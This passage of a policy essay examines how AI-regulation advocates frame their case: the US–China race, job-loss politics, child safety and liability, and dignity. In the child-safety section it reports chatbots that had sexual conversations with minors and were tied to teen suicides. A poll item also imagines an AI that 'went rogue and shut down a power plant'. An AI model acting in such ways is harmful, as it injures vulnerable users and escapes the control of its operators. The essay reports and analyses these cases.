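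He argues that this is reasonable only if three assumptions are true. The first is that a lead will last. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index showing that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power. The figures are old by the standards of the field, and users' ratings on a leaderboard don't measure military value. But the situation had not changed completely by the autumn of 2026, when Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

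The second assumption is that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can speed up innovation, but he acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. This is his weakest point, because findings about car emissions may not apply to AI. The third assumption is that winning the AI race adds more to security than rushing takes away. Abiri is more convincing on this point, because terrorists or foreign hackers can use a rushed model with poor safeguards well before it gives its maker any lasting advantage.

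Abiri makes all these arguments against the speed message in the name of national security, so his article shows that security language can support regulation. Most of the politicians and companies he quotes used that language to ask for fewer rules, though he chose his quotations to illustrate a thesis and did not count how often each message appears.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is vulnerable to the same problem. It compares the power of a country that alone had superintelligence to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. A senator who remembers only that comparison will want America to be that country. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage the attempt, but this takes longer to explain, and the senator may doubt that anyone could sabotage an American project. The paper also calls for AI-enabled weapons and more domestic chip factories, which a supporter of the speed message could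 accept while ignoring the rest.

Safety advocates who use the security message reply that export controls make it less risky to spend months on testing, because China is short of chips. They add that agreements each side can verify would then let both slow down without trusting each other. Verification matters a great deal politically. In the New Majority poll, 74% of respondents, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The question was about trust and did not cover inspection, and distrust does not necessarily rule out a verified agreement. Ronald Reagan did not trust the Soviet Union, but in 1987 he signed a missile treaty with it that let each side inspect the other's bases.

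Inspecting AI would be harder than counting missiles, because software is easy to copy and one data center looks much like another. Chip controls also have gaps. Abiri points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The controls also make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement, because it sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

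### The Trump–Xi talks

Opponents of AI rules often say that American restraint is pointless because China will never restrain itself. That claim got a partial test on September 25, 2026, when President Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese version calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but otherwise describes nearly the same arrangement.

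Neither Trump nor Xi promised to slow AI development. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control. By November 10 the plans were more specific. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

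The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents this alongside an account from China's state news agency, which quotes Xi speaking more generally about human control. So far, the specific military promise rests on an American official's description, and neither side has explained how anyone would check it.

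Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip export controls and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The claim that China won't discuss limits on AI is now hard to defend. The stronger claim, that it won't accept limits that require a sacrifice, is untested because nobody has yet asked either China or the United States to accept such limits. Public opinion may not be an obstacle. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But Chinese leaders are freer than American ones to ignore public opinion. The belief that China won't accept limits could also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even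 if China is not racing toward superintelligence now, it may feel forced to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

The incident channel may be the most useful part of the agreement for campaigners. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. Without such a requirement, the US government might have nothing to tell China when an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network. A Republican who dislikes AI regulation can therefore see mandatory reporting as a way to make the president's own deal work.

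## Job loss: the populist right and the labor left

Companies that want fewer AI rules can use the China argument to support their case. Layoffs are harder for them to use, although they can still promise that AI will create jobs and lower prices. Campaigners who lead with jobs also have allies among populists in both parties, who already do the same and blame the same companies.

### Two populist cases

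Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, says that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". Toscano and Stone later showed this passage to voters without his name. In November 2025, in the announcement of a bill he wrote with Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, Hawley said that AI was already replacing American workers and that experts thought it could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). In May 2025, Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, warned that AI would destroy entry-level office jobs for people under 30 and predicted that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

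In Hawley's view, a man who loses his job can lose his "liberty" and "worth" as well as his income, even if the government replaces his wages. So it makes sense that he tries to keep people in their jobs instead of compensating them. In September 2025, for example, he called for a ban on driverless cars and trucks.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, talks more about who owns the machines. In October 2025 his committee staff published a report claiming AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on corporate boards. These measures would let companies become more productive but shift much of the money, and some of the control, from owners to workers.

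Labor groups make a similar diagnosis in drier language. A letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, blamed "persistent power imbalances in the labor market that favor employers" for worsening the harms of workplace AI.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a milder version of the same remedy. His bill would make the AI industry pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, includes endorsements from two union presidents. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers welcomed a "Big Tech tax" that goes directly to workers and communities. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters praised the bill's focus on "the dignity of work", a phrase Hawley could easily have used.

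Hawley and Sanders could give much the same speech about what AI companies are doing to workers, but they would struggle to agree on who should pay for the remedy. Few Republicans will vote for a new tax, even on companies they attack. Kelly's fund also has a drawback for safety campaigners, because it would depend on the AI industry's money and so give the workers who benefit from it a reason to want the industry to grow.

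If the theory behind moral reframing is right, the jobs framing should appeal more to Democrats, and they do seem more worried about job loss. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were concerned about AI's threat to jobs, according to Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. But the parties barely differed on protecting workers in the AP-NORC survey, so Republicans may worry less about AI taking jobs but still want the government to act if it does.

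Layoffs could widen the gap between the parties because, as Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, AI most threatens white-collar, urban and junior workers, who lean Democratic. *AI labor politics*, a working paper, reports a hint of this pattern: counties where employers have adopted more AI tend to vote more Democratic, while those with more industrial robots do not. If voters come to see AI as a problem for young office workers in cities, Republican politicians will have less reason to talk about it. Leicht is unsure how much this matters, because anxiety about job loss affects politics more than the losses themselves and may not be concentrated in the same groups.

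### What experiments find

Before generative AI existed, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested whether telling people that machines threaten their jobs would lead them to demand protection. Her three experiments, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), made people more aware of workplace automation but did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce opposition to globalization. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants who saw evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs still opposed immigration and trade as much as before.

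Zhang and Anil Menon later tested a more alarming message. As UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not raise their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The nearer dates generally had no more effect than 2060. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, but its results are discouraging for a speaker who expects "your job will be gone in two years" to cause an uproar.

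Using AI may affect people differently from reading about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they gave participants three short work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two texts, and answering questions about a complex passage. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

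The people who used it were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they became more supportive of government-funded training and described themselves as further to the left. They answered the ideology question right after the ones about social policy, so they may have wanted to sound consistent. The shift to the left was concentrated among people without a university degree. Haslberger and colleagues think that users expected to benefit personally but worried about others, an attitude political scientists call sociotropic.

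In the same experiment, using ChatGPT made participants 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. This effect may not last outside an experiment, since concern about AI in the United States has grown along with its use.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a statement in which an invented politician said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group read nothing.

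In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that by 6.7 points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer. It also increased support for redistribution, but only about as much as the optimistic statement did, so this effect may have come from the subject rather than the warning. A second survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later showed no remaining difference between the groups on any policy.

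Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology or country. This is encouraging for anyone who wants one message for both parties, but each group had only about 1,000 Americans, so the message could still have worked several points better on one side than the other.

Other researchers have found that fear of automation does change what workers want, though they disagree about how. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that concerned workers in Spain wanted to slow down new technology, but found little sign that they wanted more compensation. But in an experiment on American workers, described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear increased demand for taxes and redistribution and made workers more inclined to join a union than to learn new skills.

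The remedies people support may depend on how they think AI affects the economy. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would replace or help workers and what it would do to wages, hiring and prices. They statistically grouped respondents by patterns in their answers and found four types. "Complementers" see AI as a tool that helps workers, "Substituters" think it replaces them, "Skeptics" doubt it will do much, and "Uncertains" have not decided (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). Substituters were significantly more likely to support automation taxes, heavy AI regulation and restrictions on immigration.

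These beliefs already follow party lines to some extent, and Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that politicians could easily exploit them. The study was a survey, however, so it cannot show whether turning someone into a Substituter would change the policies they support. It also took place in November 2023, when few people had much experience of AI at work. According to Northeastern Global News, respondents ranked retraining first and stronger regulation second, regardless of party.

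The link with immigration restrictions should worry campaigners on the left. Nicole Wu argues in *Misattributed blame* that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause, and that workers threatened by automation turn against globalization. Telling a factory town that jobs are disappearing may therefore increase support for a border wall but not for an AI law. Naming the AI company in the same sentence as the layoffs might reduce that risk, but Zhang's participants kept their views on trade after reading about automation.

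### Why worried people rarely act

Toscano and Stone asked American voters how worried they were that AI would take their job in the next two years. Forty-seven percent were not worried at all, 24% were a little worried, 27% were fairly or very worried, and 2% said it had already happened. Only about one in five college-educated voters was fairly or very worried, which seems to conflict with the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where graduates were the most worried group. The most likely explanation is that graduates expect AI to change office work eventually but don't expect to lose their own jobs by 2028.

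So the jobs framing describes a personal emergency for about a quarter of voters. Most of the others expect job loss to happen to someone else, or later. Battiston and colleagues found the same pattern. In their control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but none of the statements they tested made people significantly more afraid for their own. Worry about jobs in the country as a whole can lead people to support a policy when a pollster asks about it, but it gives them less reason to call a senator than worry about their own job would.

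Almost 43% of participants said they were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation, but only around 3% of all participants signed. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, did not significantly change people's willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered it by about 3 percentage points. Only these two statements, which were at least partly reassuring, reduced mobilization, although the paper's subtitle attributes that effect to politicizing AI in general.

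People may also see job loss as a problem they have to solve for themselves, and so retrain rather than campaign for political action. But respondents in Magistro's survey made retraining their top policy choice, which suggests that many would like the government's help with it.

Fatalism is another possible reason. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, a study of 37,097 people in 38 European countries, found that people who saw AI as replacing workers were less engaged in politics. The survey can't show that hearing about job losses causes people to give up, because people who are already discouraged may expect the worst from AI. The finding is still a reason to end a message about layoffs with something the listener can ask for.

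American politicians have little electoral reason to press the issue either. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May essay from Free Systems, argues that dislike of AI is still a long way from a backlash with concrete demands. AI had not entered Americans' top 20 issues, although as of January it was rising in importance faster than any other issue.

### Making employers report AI layoffs

The bill that Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, is a measure both populist camps can accept. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. They would have to count four things, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026):

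- layoffs because AI replaced or automated the work
- people hired because the employer adopted AI
- vacancies left open mainly because of AI
- employees retrained because of AI

The Labor Department would then publish the results. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76% of voters agreed that the federal government should make employers report when AI caused a layoff. Both Trump and Harris voters strongly supported the survey's proposals for regulating AI.

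The idea appeals to both sides because it postpones the argument about remedies. Hawley can use the reports as evidence against technology companies, and Warner can say, as he did at the announcement, that "good policy starts with good data". Unions would get figures to use in bargaining. Nobody has to vote for a tax. However, Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) points out that the bill departs from the Trump administration's line that AI is the key to American competitiveness.

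Popularity has not moved the bill very far. In the spring of 2026, AIP's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a page that tracks the Senate version, listed its introduction as the only action so far and showed two Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. A House bill with the same name followed on June 18, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026). Meanwhile senators from both parties have proposed gentler alternatives:

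| Senate proposal | What employers would have to report |
|---|---|
| Hawley and Warner, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, unfilled vacancies and retraining caused by AI, every quarter |
| Banks and Hickenlooper, AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff; data on AI adoption would be voluntary |
| Warner and Budd, Workforce Transparency Act | Nothing; companies could choose to submit data on how they use AI |

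The second bill has gained two more Republican sponsors, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the third, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. This bill is easy for companies to support because they could ignore it.

Layoff rules have also become part of a much broader federal AI bill. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* tells employers that the bill would directly affect how they manage layoffs. But the draft would also block state AI laws for three years, and labor groups oppose it, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). A campaigner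 who had asked only for job protection would have trouble explaining why the bill was a bad deal.

Even under the strictest reporting bill, layoffs caused by AI would be hard to measure. GovAI, a research center on AI policy, reviewed six bills in *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company that loses customers, buys AI software and then cuts 200 jobs could honestly cite either the lost customers or the software. It might blame AI to impress investors, or avoid mentioning it to escape bad publicity. Fox News adds that the system would rely on companies to supply accurate information and that smaller businesses might not have to report at all.

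The reports would still be useful, especially the count of unfilled vacancies. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates instead of firing anyone, a law that covers only mass layoffs will miss the change. But a company could file accurate reports while building a system that nobody can control. For someone mainly worried about loss of control, the bill is valuable mostly because it gets Republicans and Democrats used to regulating AI companies together.

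### If the forecast fails

Hawley's projection of 10–20% unemployment covers the five years to late 2030. In a labor force of about 170 million, even the lower figure would mean 17 million people out of work. So far there is little sign of unemployment on that scale. According to Roll Call, Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that "early evidence does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". Mercatus generally favors free markets, but the other witnesses also played down mass unemployment.

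The evidence of harm is strongest for young people. Some economists have found lower employment among young and entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Palagashvili agreed that these workers face slower hiring but said some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Another witness, Justin Heck of the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, warned that automating the demanding parts of a job may deprive junior staff of the experience they need to become managers.

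Even the reporting bill's sponsors, Hawley and Warner, sound less certain about job loss when they write to statisticians than when they address the public. In March 2026 they led a letter asking federal agencies for better data. The letter described "an uncertain picture" in which some uses of AI seemed likely to disrupt jobs and others to create them, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*. Four months earlier, Hawley had told the public that AI was already replacing American workers.

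Safety advocates have taken similar risks. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI. In Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, he said that more than 100,000 Americans had already lost their jobs to AI-driven layoffs. Such totals normally depend on the reasons employers give, a weakness the reporting bills are meant to fix. The number is also small compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off or fire in an ordinary month. Maruccia reports in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is* that some companies that cut jobs because of AI have begun rehiring because it did not work as well as they had hoped. Sanders's estimate of 100 million jobs is weaker still, because his staff produced it by asking ChatGPT which jobs AI could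 replace.

A failed forecast would do the most damage to people who also warn about other dangers. Dario Amodei has said that AI could soon replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he also warns about grave threats to national security. If those jobs are still there in 2030, many listeners will reasonably trust his other warnings less. None of these experiments followed a speaker whose prediction had failed, so nobody knows how much trust would be lost. But Menon and Zhang's results suggest that a speaker gains little by naming an early date, so it isn't worth the risk.

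Waiting for proof is also risky. According to GovAI's review, if Congress prepares too little, workers could lack support when they need to change jobs, and training programs may be hard to expand quickly if AI's effects arrive faster than those of earlier technologies. A speaker can make that case without predicting mass unemployment by saying that nobody knows how many jobs AI will take, but that the companies building it expect to replace a great many and should have to tell the public when they do.

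## Protecting children

Campaigners who talk about children can describe harm that has already happened to a particular child, often with a record of what the chatbot said, whereas warnings about mass layoffs depend on forecasts that may be wrong. People can understand why the parents are angry without knowing how AI works, and many voters in both parties are parents themselves.

The usual remedy, making AI companies liable when chatbots harm children, is also familiar, because parents can already sue the maker of a dangerous crib. It needs no new tax or agency, so Republicans can support it more easily than most remedies for job loss. In September 2026 Hawley called for applying the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" to AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He was talking about AI agents that might crash a hospital's emergency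 room, which suggests that people who accept liability for one kind of harm may accept it for others.

### The deaths that brought chatbots to Congress

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. She argued in her complaint that they had recklessly designed a psychologically exploitative product and marketed it to children, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that supports such lawsuits. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

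KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes two more cases. Juliana, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Police who analyzed her phone found that Character.AI chatbots had started sexual conversations with her and that she had at first asked them to stop. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT.

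Character.AI settled with Sewell's and Juliana's families in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether its product caused their deaths. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. KERA News reports at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children.

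### What voters say about liability

In January 2026, Toscano and Stone published a survey that asked voters about these harms directly. They work for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which wants more regulation of AI companies. The institute has warned against preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own AI rules. In an earlier article, Toscano and Hayden (2025) told Republicans they had "a mandate, if they want it" to put children and families ahead of Big Tech.

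Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. The complaints are only mildly reassuring, because people who hate AI may find any neutral survey too kind to it.

The survey covered almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and in six states. Five of the states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) reliably vote Republican; the sixth is Michigan. Nationally, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters.

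In the same survey, 63% opposed AI friends or companions for children. But this includes 23% who would allow them in exceptional cases, so only 40% rejected them outright. Another 30% found them acceptable if they didn't replace human friends. A politician who cites the 63% as support for a complete ban is overstating public support for one.

The parties agree even more when the question describes a specific abuse. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin*, a September 2025 Institute for Family Studies poll of 2,000 adults, found overwhelming support for prohibiting chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. According to Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows*, 96% of Trump voters and 93% of Harris voters agreed. By contrast, in an April 2025 poll by UMass Amherst political scientists Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 66% of Democrats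 and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI in general.

Moral reframing theory suggests that messages about children would do better on the left, because they appeal to care. These polls show no such pattern. One explanation is that sexual chatbots also violate ideas of purity, which gives conservatives a second reason to object. A simpler one is that almost everybody opposes them, which leaves little room for a partisan gap.

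Toscano and Stone also asked when companies should face "major financial fines or penalties":

| What the AI did | Voters who supported penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

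Voters were just as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI as for a teenager's death. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, a later poll by the Institute for Family Studies, found a similar pattern, with 87% wanting the government to evaluate AI's effects on children and families and 88% wanting it to evaluate AI for national security. Any advantage of talking about children therefore probably comes from real, memorable cases rather than from greater agreement that companies should be held responsible for the harm.

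In the January survey, even parents were more likely to worry about their children's health (51%) or about crime (50%) than about how technology was changing childhood (39%). The survey didn't offer chatbots' effects on mental health as an option, so it may understate concern about AI.

### The experiment on candidates

To find out whether these opinions might affect votes, Toscano and Stone ran a simplified candidate experiment. They asked each respondent about a single candidate, not a pair, in the respondent's own district in 2026. They randomly assigned the candidate's party and one of three stances:

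- support for laws making AI companies liable for harm to children
- support for laws limiting state regulation of AI
- support for faster permits for power plants that supply AI data centers

Respondents said whether the stance would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score is the percentage who said "more likely" minus the percentage who said "less likely". If 45% said more likely and 20% less likely, the stance would score +25.

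The table below summarizes the results. "Harris voters" includes liberals who didn't vote in 2024, and "Trump voters" includes conservatives who didn't vote.

| Candidate's stance | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to children | Favorable | Favorable |
| Limits on state AI laws | Unfavorable | About neutral nationally, unfavorable in red states |
| Faster power permits | Unfavorable | About neutral, perhaps slightly unfavorable in red states |

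In red states (the 17 where Trump did best in 2024), both Trump and Harris voters reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported preemption. Voters in blue and purple states did not react this way to Republican candidates. Toscano and Stone argue that a Republican in a safe seat therefore has reason to fear a primary challenge over the issue.

They also warn that readers should take people's reports about changing their votes "with a grain of salt". Randomization makes the comparison between stances fair but doesn't make the reports accurate. A loyal Democrat might say a stance makes her more likely to vote Republican when she only means she likes the stance. Because nobody chose between two candidates, the experiment also can't show whether a position on AI would outweigh party loyalty.

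The red-state result needs extra caution. Toscano and Stone divided the country into three groups of states after they noticed that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Splitting 6,200 people by candidate's party, stance, voter's leaning and type of state leaves an average of about 170 people in each subgroup. If half of them say the stance would change their vote either way, the margin of error on the score is about 11 points. A large penalty could still be clear, but small differences between types of state could easily be due to chance.

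The experiment also cannot separate the appeal of protecting children from the appeal of suing technology companies. That would have required a fourth stance, such as liability for harm to adults, which might have done nearly as well given the support for penalties over terrorism and power plants.

### Children and the fight over state AI laws

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to use Trump's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected partly because the moratorium would undermine state laws protecting children online. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to Congress. Garcia wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints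 from states*).

Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, offered Blackburn a compromise. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on copying performers' voices and likenesses. She accepted, then withdrew her support the day before the vote. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

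Child safety gave Blackburn a public reason to break with her party's leaders. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept supporting it. The 99–1 vote overstates how strong the opposition had been hours earlier, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed.

Whether child safety was Blackburn's main reason is much less certain. Nashville's music industry wanted to keep Tennessee's law against voice cloning, and many Republicans objected to the federal government overriding the states. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. According to StateScoop, when Politico asked Blackburn why the deal fell apart, she didn't explain.

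Supporters of preemption can also use child safety, as Cruz did in his compromise. He hoped to win over senators who cared mostly about children by exempting laws that protect them, while still blocking many other AI laws. The compromise failed partly because critics thought the exemption was weak. States could still have lost the power to enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

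Later in 2025, Republican leaders again failed to attach preemption to a must-pass bill. In December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts that followed, including the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve state protections for minors. Campaigners worried mainly about loss of control could therefore lose the state rules they care about most, while the laws protecting children survive.

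In November, Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one. Democrats had just won majorities in both the House and the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their win probably explains her change of position better than concern for children does.

Adding protections for children doesn't always save a broader bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, along with child protection plans for popular chatbots. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. His victory fits Toscano and Stone's finding about red states,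 but it is a single primary, and voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

AI companies have also learned to work with this framing. In Colorado, Google helped a health nonprofit write a bill on children and chatbots, according to an unnamed source quoted by KERA News. The final law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, and one critic says ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could claim an exemption. Sean Camacho, a Democratic sponsor, says the exemptions protect ordinary commercial uses, such as a chatbot that helps someone fix a car. Juliana's mother had asked to help shape the bill, but its sponsors introduced it without her input.

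### Age checks, free speech and moral panic

A company that owes special duties to children has to know which users are children. Critics on the left and right worry that companies will find out by asking everyone for identification or scanning their faces. In the debate over the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers online platforms more broadly, this concern has divided people who all say they want to protect children.

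The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to design features that don't contribute to harms such as sexual exploitation and suicidal behavior. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved it unanimously in August 2026. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, then blocked a quick vote in the full Senate. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* explains that he thinks platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid being sued. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposes the bill on free speech grounds. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for it in committee but fears that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people.

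In June 2026 the House passed a weaker version without the duty of reasonable care, and 84% of Republicans but only 55% of Democrats voted for it. So the parties can agree almost completely on the goal and still divide over a bill. The vote doesn't measure concern about speech very well, though, because some critics of the House version thought it did too little to protect children.

Supporters reply that neither bill requires age checks under its Kids Online Safety provisions. The Congressional Research Service says some platforms may use age checks anyway, but others could give every user the same protections. That would avoid the privacy problem but would also restrict adults. Campaigners who want to keep civil libertarians' support could ask for safeguards that suit all users, such as requiring a chatbot to stop role-playing and offer help when a user mentions suicide.

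The free speech objection also applies to lawsuits. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the right-leaning think tank AEI, describes a long line of cases in which courts protected media companies from liability for allegedly harmful speech, even when a minor had died. In Garcia's case, however, the judge let the lawsuit continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This gives supporters of liability a good reply, because they can hold a company responsible for how it built a chatbot without banning any subject. But it was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts may disagree.

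Another objection is that this is a moral panic like earlier ones. In the 1980s, grieving parents blamed heavy metal songs and Dungeons & Dragons for their children's suicides, and the courts rejected their claims. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, makes a similar comparison, arguing that the First Amendment has blocked such lawsuits against other media for decades. Campaigners sometimes invite the charge. Toscano and Stone write that a growing number of Americans seem to have firsthand experience of chatbots "destroying human lives and relationships", but the only firsthand account they describe is one parent's comment in their survey.

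An important weakness of the comparison with songs and games is that a chatbot replies to what a particular child has just told it, and its maker can design it to recognize a child in danger. A campaigner can use chat logs to show that a company's product failed a particular child. But suicide usually has several causes, and 75 lawsuits can't show whether chatbots have made it more common among teenagers. She would need evidence about teenagers in general to claim that chatbots are causing a wave of suicides.

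## Human dignity and religious arguments

People who argue from human dignity can object to a chatbot even if it hurts nobody, while campaigners who talk about children have to show that chatbots hurt them. Suppose a lonely boy becomes happier because a chatbot plays the part of his father. A dignity critic would still object that fatherhood is a human calling and that the boy needs someone who can love him.

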